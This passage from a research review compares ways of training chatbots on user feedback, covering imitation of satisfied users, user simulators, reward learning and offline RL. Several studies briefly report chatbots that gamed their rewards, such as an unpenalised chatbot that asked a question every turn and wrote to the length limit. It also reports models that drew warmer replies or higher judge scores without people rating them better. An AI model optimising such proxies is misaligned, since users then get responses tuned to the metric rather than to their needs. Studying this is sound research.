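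The classifier was nevertheless fairly good. Hancock and colleagues measured it by its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged replies that were bad with the share of bad replies it flagged, and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored 0.84 with 1,000 labels, still missing about one bad reply in six, and 0.90 with 40,000.

The team compared it with two simpler methods. One treated the chatbot's uncertainty about what to say as a sign of a mistake. This scored at most 0.56, because to catch nearly all the bad replies, it raised so many alarms that 61% were false. Uncertainty is a poor sign of a mistake in small talk, where "Yes, I love seafood!" and "Yuck, fish is gross" can both be good answers to the same question. The other method searched for typical phrases of complaint. Its alarms were right 91% of the time, but it found only 27% of the bad replies.

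The comparison with uncertainty isn't quite fair, because the classifier used the user's reaction to the chatbot's reply, while uncertainty was measured before the user reacted.

### What the copied messages added

To measure progress, the team gave the chatbot a conversation between two people and 20 possible next messages. One was the real next message, and the other 19 were picked at random from other conversations. Accuracy is how often the chatbot ranked the real message first, and guessing would give 5%.

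| Added to the human-human examples | 20,000 examples | 40,000 | 60,000 | 131,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.3 | 36.2 | 39.1 | 44.7 |
| 60,000 copied user turns | 35.4 | 37.9 | 40.2 | 45.0 |
| 60,000 feedback replies | 37.8 | 40.6 | 42.2 | 45.8 |
| Both | 39.7 | 42.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 |

Copying satisfied users helped a chatbot that had little other data. It added 5.1 points when the chatbot started from 20,000 human-human examples, but only 0.3 when it started from all 131,000, less than the typical variation between training runs. With all 131,000 examples, a smaller batch of 20,000 copied turns had scored slightly higher, at 45.5, so the small gain wasn't due to a shortage of copied turns.

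Copied turns also improved accuracy less per example than ordinary human conversation did. Doubling the human-human examples from 20,000 to 40,000 raised accuracy to 36.2, more than 60,000 copied turns achieved. The comparison favours the human-human examples somewhat, because the test messages come from the same kind of conversation. But copied turns cost almost nothing to collect once people are using the chatbot, and Hancock and colleagues expected deployed systems to gather a hundred times as many copied turns as paid examples. They didn't test whether the gains would continue at that scale.

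When data were scarce, filtering out dissatisfied turns contributed less than the copying itself. When the team included dissatisfied turns in the 60,000, accuracy fell by 1.2 points with 20,000 human-human examples and by 0.6 with 131,000. With 20,000 examples, unfiltered copying would have given most of the benefit, about 3.9 of the 5.1 points. With 131,000, it would have left the chatbot at about 44.4, marginally worse than with no copying. A better-trained chatbot has less to gain from more average messages, so the bad ones matter more.

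### Why asking was worth more

Feedback replies were consistently more useful than copied user turns. On average, 20,000 replies helped about as much as 60,000 copied turns, although nearly half of the replies would have made no sense as lines in a conversation. Feedback probably helped more because the chatbot asks for it right after failing, so every reply concerns something it can't yet do, whereas it copies users when the conversation is already going well.

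An experiment on the age of the data supports this explanation. The team collected 40,000 feedback replies with a single version of the chatbot and reached an accuracy of 36.7. When they retrained the chatbot halfway through, so that the second 20,000 replies were about the newer version's mistakes, accuracy rose to 37.1, a small but statistically significant gain. Retraining did not help with copied turns, where accuracy was 35.4 without it and 35.3 with it.

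Asking puts more of a burden on the user, however. The first 40,000 replies came from 17,250 conversations, so the chatbot stopped to apologise an average of more than twice per conversation, typically with ten turns per speaker. Paid workers put up with this, but people chatting for pleasure might have ignored the question or left, and the experiment does not show how many would have answered.

### Copying the chatbot's own replies

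Training the chatbot to imitate its own replies lowered its accuracy, even when users seemed satisfied and the replies were therefore presumably good. Adding about 32,000 replies with satisfaction estimates above 0.5 cut accuracy from 30.3 to 22.7, and without this filter it fell to 19.3. Accuracy also dropped, from 44.7 to 40.4, when the filtered replies were added to 131,000 human-human examples.

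An estimate above 0.5 only suggests that a reply wasn't terrible, so the team also trained a classifier to pick out excellent replies by distinguishing those rated 5 from those rated 1 to 3. With more than 34,000 examples, at most 70% of the replies it selected were excellent, even when it had to find only a tenth of the excellent ones. Hancock and colleagues explain that users react to bad replies in a few similar ways, by expressing confusion or asking for clarification, whereas their reactions to good replies look like ordinary conversation. The classifier would therefore have to learn what makes a reply good, which was what the chatbot itself was trying to learn.

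The self-feeding chatbot often made mistakes, so a large share of what it copied from itself was wrong. User turns were much safer to imitate because people wrote them. A stronger chatbot, with ratings from people instead of a classifier's estimates, would have better responses of its own to copy.

### What the test measured

These figures measure how well the chatbot predicts what a crowdworker would write, which is a reasonable goal for small talk but differs from how enjoyable the chatbot is to talk to. Many of the messages counted as wrong may have been good replies. When the team increased the number of candidates from 20 to 10,000, the best chatbot ranked the real message first only 2.8% of the time, against 2.5% without the deployment data. The team didn't have people compare the retrained chatbot with the original, so the experiment doesn't show that training a chatbot to copy satisfied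 users makes its own users more satisfied.

The models were small even for 2019. They had one or two layers, read only the last two messages and picked their replies from about 128,000 lines that people had written in PersonaChat. Copied turns could therefore teach the chatbot to choose better among existing lines. A modern language model composes its own text, so it could also pick up users' spelling, tone and false beliefs. The data kept some of the messiness of real use, because the team did not remove the conversations of a few workers who wrote poor messages, misunderstood the instructions or tried to use the chatbot to look things up. However, all the workers were paid to keep talking, and none needed the chatbot to solve a problem.

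### Copying people who use an assistant

People who do have a problem to solve write very different messages. Naous and colleagues trained a model to imitate such users with data from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ChatGPT and users in 192 countries. They did not filter for satisfaction because they wanted to simulate real users, who are often dissatisfied. They did remove repetitive material, including one prompt template that accounted for 81,196 conversations. Each conversation also supplied one extra training example, whose correct output was a signal that the user had left.

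The larger model, UserLM-8b, became much better at predicting users than an assistant of the same size. The team measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each token. On conversations from people who weren't in the training data, with a summary of what each user wanted, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 4.3 and the assistant 21.4. On a separate dataset, the figures were 7.4 and 36.3.

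The model also picked up users' habits. A program that detects AI-written text gave its opening messages an average 80% chance of being human-written, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's when it played a user. The model was also far better than GPT-4o at stopping where the real user had stopped. When its partner couldn't answer a question and proposed a different topic, it stuck to its question 95% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. Naous and colleagues remark that a model playing a user needs some stubbornness, while an assistant needs flexibility.

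Most of these habits would be faults in an assistant. Users leave out details, reveal what they want bit by bit, and end the conversation once they have it.

Models that imitate user turns can serve as practice partners for assistants. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of mathematics and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure closer to real use, but some of the drop may come from flaws in the simulator. UserLM-8b passed on only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and often invented extra demands, such as a particular name for a function. To make it usable, the team also had to block certain opening words, prevent it from ending the conversation, reject messages that repeated earlier text, and discard messages longer than 25 words. Long messages tended to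 give away the whole problem, so the length limit makes the assistant's job harder by design.

### How faithful the imitation is

Research from 2026 has compared simulators like this one with real people, and with assistants instructed to play a user. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing. They had a language model describe the user's behaviour in each conversation, such as how the user phrased requests and reacted to answers. They sorted these descriptions into 500 groups and measured how far the mix of behaviours differed from that of real users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shop scenarios, then ran 31 simulators through the same scenarios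 and customer-service agent. Their index runs from 0 to 100 and combines the simulator's behaviour, its ratings of the agent and how often the agent succeeded with the simulator.

| Test | UserLM-8b | Best assistant playing a user | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: difference from real users (lower is better) | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Coding: difference from real users (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
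| Customer service: similarity to real users (higher is better) | 62.0 | 76.0 | 92.7 |

UserLM-8b came closest to real users on writing, but six of the other simulators beat it on coding. Mehri and colleagues warn that its writing result may be inflated because it was trained on WildChat, which was also the source of the test conversations. In customer service, which is further from its training data, it did considerably worse than the best assistants. Zhou and colleagues found that it sometimes switched roles and introduced itself as the customer-service agent. It also expressed certainty more often than people did, in 10.6% of messages compared with 1.0%, and gave almost twice as many order numbers and similar details per message.

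The assistants, by contrast, were too pleasant. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and almost never wrote a short one. The agent also succeeded more often with most general-purpose models than with people. Its success rate was 63.6% with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. It succeeded less often with UserLM-8b and three other specially trained simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues don't take this as a sign of realism, because they think these small models followed the scenarios badly.

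These results suggest that filtering for satisfied users would be a mistake when building a user simulator. The simulator also has to reproduce impatience, vagueness and complaints, which assistants leave out when they play a user.

Wording may also be the wrong thing to copy. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, point out that someone can object to a plan by calling it a "bad idea" or by sarcastically praising it. A model that learns from the exact words may reproduce the person's emojis but not their disagreement. Their model first writes down the person's likely stance, emotion, beliefs and so on. A second language model scores these against what the person really wrote, and the first model learns from that score by reinforcement learning. Across six datasets, including book reviews, political comments and chats with assistants, it scored 16.3% higher on average than the best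 of the alternatives, which included plain imitation. In another test, 111 people answered a Reddit post and then saw simulated versions of their answers. About 56% of them rated the new model's version as mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, compared with 45% for the best competitor.

The advantage doesn't hold in every setting. A version trained on Reddit opinions scored 46.9 in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service test, well below UserLM-8b. In Mehri and colleagues' comparison, it was among the best on coding but worse than UserLM-8b on writing.

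In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) observe that user simulators fill gaps in a user's description with the behaviour of a generic user. They wrote a description from a real conversation, had a simulator replay the conversation, and revised the description wherever the simulated user had behaved differently from the real one. A language model rated the likeness between the two at 3.4 out of 10 at first and 6.1 after ten rounds. The simulator hadn't changed, so a good part of the original gap came from the description.

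In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) try to supply some of the information missing from the logs. They first trained their simulator, built at Meta, to imitate user turns in the same way as UserLM-8b. They then trained it on conversations whose users also reported why they had sent each message and what they thought of each answer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward 13 kinds of behaviour they had found in real conversations, such as withholding a requirement or dodging a clarifying question. On a test of how closely simulated conversations follow real ones, the simulator scored 94.0, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5, the highest-scoring assistant.

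Phan and colleagues also repeated the customer-service comparison with a newer agent, GPT-5.5. They report that it succeeded with 63.6% of real users and with 82% to 84% of users played by three leading assistants. With the specially trained simulators, its success rate stayed within 10.3 points of its rate with real users. But Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with the older GPT-5.2. If the figure for real users comes from that earlier study, part of the gap comes from a better agent rather than easier customers.

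### Training an assistant on imitated users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether imitating user turns can improve an assistant indirectly. They trained a small assistant by reinforcement learning in conversations of up to five rounds with a simulated user, while two other language models scored the whole conversation. They repeated the training with several simulators and kept everything else the same. One simulator had learned to imitate user turns from WildChat. Others were versions of the same underlying model instructed to play a user.

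In the main test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with the help of two assistants side by side, and chose the better reply at each turn. They preferred the assistant that had practised with the imitated user to the untrained one 58.1% of the time. They preferred the assistant that had practised with a role-playing model to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which was not a detectable difference. When they compared the two trained assistants directly, they preferred the one that had practised with the imitated user 57.3% of the time.

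Better imitation also produced better assistants. Suh and colleagues built imitators of three sizes and found that larger ones predicted real users' messages more accurately. On a benchmark of real requests, with language models as judges, the assistant trained with the smallest imitator beat the untrained assistant 67.9% of the time, and the one trained with the largest beat it 75.0% of the time. Using a larger role-playing model brought no significant gain. A more capable assistant writes more fluently when playing a user, but real users aren't especially fluent.

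The improvement was mainly in how the assistant dealt with people. It was largest in creative writing, role play and editing, while the differences in mathematics and programming were not significant. Some participants found the new assistant too wordy or too literary. The human test covered only writing. The assistant had 3 billion parameters, and larger assistants might gain less.

Phan and colleagues report a similar benefit for agents that carry out tasks. Agents trained with the researchers' simulator averaged 29.5 points across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. Both groups were tested on nine simulated users that neither had trained with, but not on real people.

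A simulator trained to imitate users supplies the conversations, and a reward determines what the assistant learns from them. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the reward came from language models, so the assistant could also learn to produce responses that those models score highly. People preferred the resulting assistant, which suggests that it learned more than this. The simulator was also trained on conversations that people had with ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024, and users may respond differently to a newer assistant. Suh and colleagues checked this with a second simulator, trained on later conversations with other models. The assistant that had practised with the first simulator scored 82.8 out of 100 with the second, compared with 76.8 for the best assistant that had practised with role-playing models.

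## Experiments that compare imitation and reward on the same feedback

The most direct test would train one copy of a chatbot to write what its satisfied users wrote, train a second copy by RLHF on the same users' judgements, and let people try both. No published experiment appears to do this. Researchers have instead compared different ways of learning from the same feedback. In these studies, imitation usually means copying good answers, either corrections written by users or chatbot answers that users approved. The methods described as reward learning range from reinforcement learning to methods that are nearly imitation themselves.

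### Learning from a teacher's replies

Weston compared three methods on questions about little stories. To create the training data, a program answered the questions and a scripted teacher reacted. The program was given the right answer to a fixed share of the questions and guessed the rest. Plain imitation copied all of its answers, and reward-based imitation copied only those the teacher had rewarded. Forward prediction, described earlier, learned to predict the teacher's next message. It is the only one of the three that trains on the human side of the conversation, which here came from a script.

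The table gives the percentage of test questions that the learner then answered correctly.

| Teacher's feedback | Questions the program knew | Copying all answers | Copying rewarded answers | Predicting the teacher's reply | Prediction plus rewarded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Right" or "wrong", with rewards | 50% | 79 | 99 | 93 | 99 |
| "Right" or "wrong", with rewards | 1% | 21 | 91 | 30 | 96 |
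| Corrections, half the rewards missing | 50% | 90 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Corrections, half the rewards missing | 1% | 22 | 59 | 99 | 99 |
| Corrections, no rewards | 50% | 90 | 20 | 100 | 98 |
| Corrections, no rewards | 1% | 19 | 29 | 99 | 99 |

Copying everything worked fairly well when the program had the right answers to half the questions and guessed the rest. Its wrong guesses were spread evenly over the possible places, so the right answer was still the most common one. When it had only 1% of the answers, the learner was copying almost nothing but guesses. Reward-based imitation worked much better with bad answers but needed the rewards. Forward prediction needed informative replies, and when those replies gave corrections, the quality of the original answers hardly affected the results.

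Forward prediction can learn something even when the only feedback is "right" or "wrong", but it does worse when the mistakes are skewed toward one answer. When Weston made the program answer "bathroom" in half of the cases where it would otherwise have guessed, accuracy fell from 93% to 68%.

Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, made the test more realistic. The learner now answered for itself, so its own mistakes determined what feedback it received. They also added REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. After each answer, it changes the network by

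(r − b) × ∇ log p(answer)

where r is the reward, b is the reward the learner expected, and ∇ log p(answer) is the direction of change that makes the answer more probable. If the learner expected 0.7, a rewarded answer (r = 1) becomes more probable with weight 0.3, and an unrewarded one (r = 0) becomes less probable with weight 0.7. REINFORCE therefore learns from failures too, while reward-based imitation ignores them.

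In the simulations, the two methods did about equally well, provided that reward-based imitation sometimes answered at random. Otherwise, it could get stuck on a few answers and never discover the others. The similar results are less surprising given that, if b is zero, unrewarded answers have no effect and REINFORCE makes the learner imitate its rewarded answers.

Over several rounds of collecting feedback and retraining, the accuracy of reward-based imitation rose steadily from 74% to 98%. Forward prediction started at 99% but later swung between 100% and about 30%. Once the forward-prediction learner was nearly always right, it received almost only praise, so it learned to predict praise whatever the answer. Balancing the kinds of reply in the training data kept its accuracy at about 97%.

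Li and colleagues then trained a chatbot on 1,000 film questions with known answers, had it answer another 10,000, and asked crowdworkers to comment on these answers in their own words. The workers wrote remarks such as "That's a movie genre and not the name of the writer", and sometimes added the right answer.

| Training data | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| 1,000 questions with correct answers | 33.3% |
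| The same, plus the chatbot's rewarded answers | 37.5% |
| The same, plus prediction of the workers' comments | 35.8% |
| The same, plus rewarded answers and comments | 44.1% |
| 10,000 questions with correct answers | 47.6% |

Rewarded answers added little by themselves, probably because the chatbot earned rewards only on questions it could already answer, which were about a third of the questions. The comments also covered its failures. Using both rewards and comments gave about three quarters of the improvement that 10,000 correct answers would have given. It also made the method robust to missing rewards. Accuracy was still 43.1% when the new questions had no rewards.

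Forward prediction depended heavily on the content of the comments. It scored 18.8%, well below the chatbot's starting point, when scripted comments contained only "right" or "wrong", and 36.1% when they included the correct answer.

All this feedback was truthful. Weston's scripted teacher never praised a wrong answer. Li and colleagues assigned rewards by checking the chatbot's answers against known ones, and showed the workers the correct answers before they commented. Both studies tested the effects of wrong answers from the chatbot and missing rewards, but neither tested the effects of false rewards.

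### Ratings and corrections from the same users

Xu and colleagues collected several kinds of feedback on the same conversations. 152 workers invented 1,108 tasks for a chatbot, such as finding healthy recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway. Workers then attempted these tasks with internet-connected chatbots and marked each reply as good or bad. When a reply was bad, they described the problem in their own words and corrected the reply or the search behind it. The conversation then continued as if the chatbot had got it right, so even a weak chatbot could make progress.

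The team used this feedback to improve two chatbots of similar size. BlenderBot 2 searches the internet and replies directly from what it finds, while SeeKeR first writes down the relevant information and bases its reply on that.

Imitation here meant fine-tuning the chatbot on the replies that users had written as corrections, and optionally on its own approved replies. The team also trained a small reward model on the good and bad marks. In reranking, the chatbot writes several candidate replies and sends the one that the reward model scores highest. The method they call reward-based learning fine-tunes the chatbot on the highest-scoring candidates, so it is imitation of examples selected using a reward model.

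The marks can also steer a reply while the chatbot is writing it. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, built a network with two outputs for every possible next token. The first is the ordinary probability of the token, P_LM. The second, P_good, estimates the probability that the text is still acceptable once that token has been added. DIRECTOR combines them as

P(token) = P_LM(token) × P_good(token)^γ / Z

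where γ sets the influence of the second output and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a chatbot is about to name Finland's currency. Its first output gives "krone" 60% and "euro" 40%, but its second rates them 0.1 and 0.9. With γ = 1, the products are 0.06 and 0.36, so it writes "euro" 86% of the time.

DIRECTOR trains both of its outputs on good replies and only the second on bad ones, so it imitates approved replies and also learns from rejected ones what to avoid. It can adjust a reply in the middle of a sentence, whereas reranking needs at least one good complete reply among the candidates. In one of the original tests, Arora and colleagues had chatbots respond to toxic comments. An independent classifier judged 61% of the ordinary chatbot's replies safe, compared with 75% with reranking and 90% with DIRECTOR. In normal conversation, DIRECTOR's replies matched human ones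 about as well as the ordinary chatbot's did.

Xu and colleagues had workers talk to the improved chatbots, mark each reply and rate the whole conversation out of 5.

| Method | BlenderBot 2: good replies | Rating | SeeKeR: good replies | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 33.2% | 3.09 | 49.3% | 3.52 |
| Predicting users' comments | 37.0% | 3.22 | 51.3% | 3.55 |
| Imitating corrected replies | 40.3% | 3.37 | 52.2% | 3.47 |
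| Reward-based learning | 36.4% | 2.83 | not tested | not tested |
| Reranking | 36.1% | 3.00 | 53.7% | 3.55 |
| DIRECTOR with good and bad marks | 37.8% | 3.07 | 55.5% | 3.48 |
| Imitating corrections to each component | 42.0% | 3.35 | 56.7% | 3.64 |
| DIRECTOR with component corrections and marks | 47.0% | 3.38 | 59.1% | 3.73 |

With BlenderBot 2, imitating corrected replies beat all three methods that used only the marks, but with SeeKeR the order was reversed. This may be because marks mostly help a chatbot choose among replies it could already produce. BlenderBot 2 gave a good reply only a third of the time, so it would have gained more from being shown replies it couldn't produce itself. SeeKeR gave a good reply about half the time, so it would have had more good replies to choose from. But the gaps are only about three percentage points, and two chatbots are too few to establish a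 pattern.

Every method that used only marks gave BlenderBot 2 more good replies, but none improved its rating for whole conversations, and reward-based learning lowered that rating from 3.09 to 2.83. All the methods that used what people had written improved the rating. A chatbot trained only on marks may learn to avoid replies that people would mark as bad without becoming more helpful with the task as a whole.

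The best results came from combining imitation with marks. Unlike a mark on the final reply, corrections to search queries and search results show at which step the chatbot went wrong. These corrections were also useful for training other chatbots. BlenderBot 3, a much larger model that Meta also released to the public, was trained on them and other data and gave good replies 64.8% of the time.

The comparison doesn't account for the extra effort of writing corrections. Xu and colleagues warn that requests for detailed feedback could discourage unpaid users. For the same amount of users' time, a public chatbot might collect many more marks than corrections, and the experiment doesn't show whether the marks or the corrections would then be more useful.

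### Rewriting answers after users object

Ordinary users rarely write out the answer they wanted, but they do object, clarify and ask again. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant on such messages, which made up about a quarter of all user messages in WildChat by their count. Both variants of their method, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), begin with a language model summarising in up to five points how each user likes to be answered.

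In the first variant, user-guided rewrites, the model reads the user's objection and revises its earlier answer. The model then trains with DPO on preference pairs, each made of an original answer and its revision, with the revision as the better answer. The user's words only help the model write the revision and are never a training target.

The second variant, user-based rewards, also works for requests without a follow-up. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and an existing reward model scores them using the summary of the user's preferences. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair. The model is trained with online DPO, so it keeps generating new answers during training. Users supply the requests and the history used for the summary, but they don't judge the answers.

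The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, they kept only the user messages from WildChat and had Llama write new answers between them. Llama then revised these new answers, but the users had been objecting to ChatGPT's, so some objections must have fitted badly.

OpenAI's o3 model then compared the trained assistants' answers with ChatGPT's original ones in later conversations from 100 users, choosing between them with the user's preferences taken into account. The last column gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of single requests, corrected for answer length.

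| Training | Wins against ChatGPT's original answers | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| New answers written without the user's objection | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| User-guided rewrites | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without knowledge of the user | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| User-based rewards | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Both variants improved the assistant a great deal, but most of the improvement didn't depend on what users had said. Having the model write a fresh answer without seeing the objection raised its win rate by 13.8 points, and showing it the objection added another 5.7. On AlpacaEval, where no user history is available, the objections made almost no difference. Ten people compared the trained assistants with the original Llama and preferred the trained ones in 72.6% of cases for user-guided rewrites and 74.0% for user-based rewards.

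Jin and colleagues also ran supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers from the same pairs. This is close to a controlled comparison of imitation and preference learning, because both methods use the same good answers and only DPO also uses the bad ones. DPO did better for both variants, on real users' conversations and on the standard tests. They attribute this to the lack of bad examples in fine-tuning, which leaves nothing in its training to distinguish a good answer from a bad one.

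The evidence for this explanation is stronger for the rewrites than for the user-based rewards. With user-based rewards, DPO also received fresh answers during training, so the bad examples may not account for the whole difference. In both variants, the model wrote the preferred answers itself. Imitating text that a model already tends to write may teach it less than imitating a person who knows more, so the result is weak evidence about the value of copying users' corrections.

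### The judge behind the filter

Filtering made a larger difference than any other choice that Jin and colleagues tested. With filtering, user-guided rewrites improved the assistant by 23.4 points on users' conversations and 17.7 points on the standard tests, compared with only 2.5 and 3.3 points without it. The main results imply somewhat different figures, but the discrepancy is far too small to change this conclusion.

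The researchers used a reward model for much of the filtering. They discarded any rewrite that scored lower than the original answer, since some objections lead to a worse answer. They then kept only pairs in which the rejected answer was long and reasonably good and the two scores were at most one point apart. Short or poor answers, or answers of very different quality, often mean that the request was unclear.

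Users' raw objections were therefore of little use as training data until a separate reward model had selected among them. The supervised fine-tuning also used the selected answers, so both sides of the comparison relied on a reward model. If that model has a systematic bias, such as toward a formal tone, the filter can pass it on to a chatbot that never trains on a reward directly. The filter could also discard a revision that suited an unusual user if the reward model favors more conventional answers. Giving the reward model a summary of the user's preferences should reduce this risk, but a five-point summary will miss some of them.

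### Whether bad examples help

In another experiment, including bad examples made learning worse. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, had crowdworkers describe abstract shapes to a model, which had to select the right three to five out of ten. The researchers used a copy of the model from before training to judge, from each worker's next messages, whether the worker had approved of the selection. They then compared three ways of training on these judgements: imitating only the approved selections, using REINFORCE on both approved and rejected ones, and using KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only single examples marked good or bad.

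Imitating approved selections worked best. Over six rounds, it raised the share of games the model completed from 31% to 82%. REINFORCE came second. Training with KTO became unstable, and the model started to produce invalid commands. Chen and colleagues point out that the model can choose among a great many selections, so learning that one is wrong gives it little information about which is right.

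This may explain why their result differs from that of Jin and colleagues. In RLHI, every bad answer is paired with a better answer to the same request, so the model can learn from the difference, whereas a rejected selection in the shape game came with no alternative. KTO may also have been unstable because the team retrained that model from its previous version each round, while the others started afresh.

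However, pairing good and bad examples doesn't always make preference learning better. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, studied a writing assistant whose users edit its drafts. An edited draft can serve as a text to imitate or as the better half of a preference pair, and the amount of editing can serve as a penalty.

The paper's theory shows when each use of the edits should work. Suppose the user turns each draft into the ideal text with a probability of at least g. Under the paper's assumptions about editing, the distribution of edited texts is then at most (1 − g) times as far from the ideal as the distribution of drafts. A model that imitates the edits perfectly gets no closer to the ideal than the edits do. If g is 0.8, at most a fifth of the original distance remains, but if g is 0.1, as much as nine tenths can remain, however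 many edits the model sees. Preference learning avoids this limit because even a half-finished edit shows which direction is better. But it requires that users tend to edit towards better texts in a regular way, and that the drafts cover enough of the possible texts.

To test this, the researchers simulated users with a language model. A "thorough" user corrected everything it disliked, and a "partial" user corrected only some of it each time. The table shows how much editing the thorough user still had to do after training, relative to the draft's length, so lower is better.

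| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating edited drafts | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on edited and original drafts | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, imitation did badly when it learned from partial edits, and DPO did better. With thorough edits, imitation did better on summaries and DPO did better on emails. A training fault may partly explain DPO's poor result on summaries, since its models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetitions. Training on both objectives gave by far the best summaries, but it did no better than the untrained assistant on emails with partial edits. Misra and colleagues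 did not run the version that learns from cost by reinforcement learning, and no real people took part.

*Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022) compares human demonstrations and human ratings more directly, using a game. A person types instructions to a computer-controlled partner that moves around a virtual world collecting cards, and presses a button to approve or disapprove as it moves. The partner first learned from 8,790 instructions that human players had carried out, and then from users' ratings of its own moves. Its accuracy in following instructions rose by 15.4 percentage points over the longest experiment. Suhr and Artzi found that it learned roughly as much from ratings as it would have from further human demonstrations.

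The demonstrations came from people in the partner's own role, so this is a fairer test of imitation than having an assistant copy its users' questions. But the partner had only five actions (forward, backward, left, right and stop). When a user rejects one, only four remain, so a rating narrows down the right move much more than a thumbs-down narrows down the right answer to an open question.

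## Experiments that score the chatbot's answers by how users reply

Unlike the players in Suhr and Artzi's game, people chatting with a bot rarely rate its answers, but they often reply, and the reply may show what they thought of the answer. Several research groups have trained chatbots on this evidence without teaching them to imitate the replies. Early methods reduced each reply to a score, such as a measure of how cheerful it was. Newer methods use the language model to determine what the reply implies about each word of the answer.

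### Rewards from sentiment and laughter

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues put more than 40 small-talk chatbots on a website and collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's answer. They rewarded an answer if the user's reply was positive in tone or more positive than before, if the user typed many words or kept chatting for longer, and if the reply contained laughter, which they measured by counting "ha"s. They also rewarded answers that asked a question or were similar in meaning to the user's message.

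The team trained the chatbot offline, meaning that it learned only from stored conversations and couldn't try out new answers on people. This let them test each version before releasing it, in case it had learned something offensive from its users. But offline training also makes it hard to correct overestimates of reward. The algorithm, Q-learning, estimates how much reward will follow each possible next word and favours the word with the highest estimate. The vocabulary had 20,000 words, and most sequences of words never occurred in the data, so many estimates were little better than guesses. Choosing the highest estimate tends to select the most inflated guesses. A chatbot still talking to people would try such a word, earn less than expected and lower its estimate. An offline chatbot can't make this correction, so the error remains and also distorts the estimates for earlier words.

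The team therefore penalised departures from the original language model. The reward for each word became

r / c + log p(word) − log π(word)

where p is the word's probability under the original model, π is its probability under the chatbot in training, and c sets how little the reward counts relative to the penalty. If the original model gives a word a probability of 0.1% and the new chatbot gives it 50%, using the word costs log 500, or about 6.2. Averaged over the chatbot's answers, this is the same kind of penalty that RLHF uses. As a further precaution, the team computed each estimate of future reward several times with random parts of the network switched off, and used the lowest.

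Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and always wrote the maximum of 30 tokens, producing lines like "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it wrote recognisable English and became polite, cheerful and supportive. Crowdworkers rated each chatbot from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including fluency and empathy, for a total between 5 and 35. The best penalised chatbot scored 14.7 and the unpenalised one 11.9.

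A follow-up study, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), used 45,179 exchanges and 80 new raters. The table also shows how many positive signals, such as laughter, each chatbot drew from the people it talked to, in standard deviations from the average.

| Chatbot | Total rating | Rating for diversity | Positive signals from users |
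|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 16.0 | 4.1 | −0.04 |
| Reward with penalty, first version | 12.2 | 2.7 | 0.10 |
| Reward with penalty, second version | 11.3 | 2.3 | 0.25 |
| Best-scoring word among samples from the original model | 10.2 | 3.2 | −0.20 |
| Reward without penalty | 8.7 | 1.2 | 0.01 |

People replied more warmly to the penalised chatbots than to the original model, as the training rewarded, but the same people rated them lower. In the 2019 study, the trained chatbots had also drawn more positive signals than the original model but no better quality ratings. The largest gap in the 2020 ratings was in diversity, because the trained chatbots repeated themselves. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the dataset was too small, so the chatbots kept returning to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards.

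Both studies also trained chatbots on one reward at a time. In 2019, the chatbot trained on the sentiment of users' replies had the highest total, 15.4, compared with 13.6 for conversation length and 13.0 for users' up and down votes. In 2020, the chatbot trained to avoid repetition scored highest, at 15.5, while sentiment and votes scored 14.4 and 14.5. None reached the original model's 16.0, although the margins of error were about two points either way. Jaques and colleagues argue that signals in users' replies are better for training than votes, because users seldom vote. That is a good argument about the quantity of data, but the 2020 ratings don't show that sentiment produced a better chatbot than votes did.

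Before training, the 2020 study also compared the rewards with users' votes. Answers that users had voted up drew warmer replies but didn't come from longer conversations, so the team dropped conversation length as a reward.

### Choosing the answer likely to get the best reply

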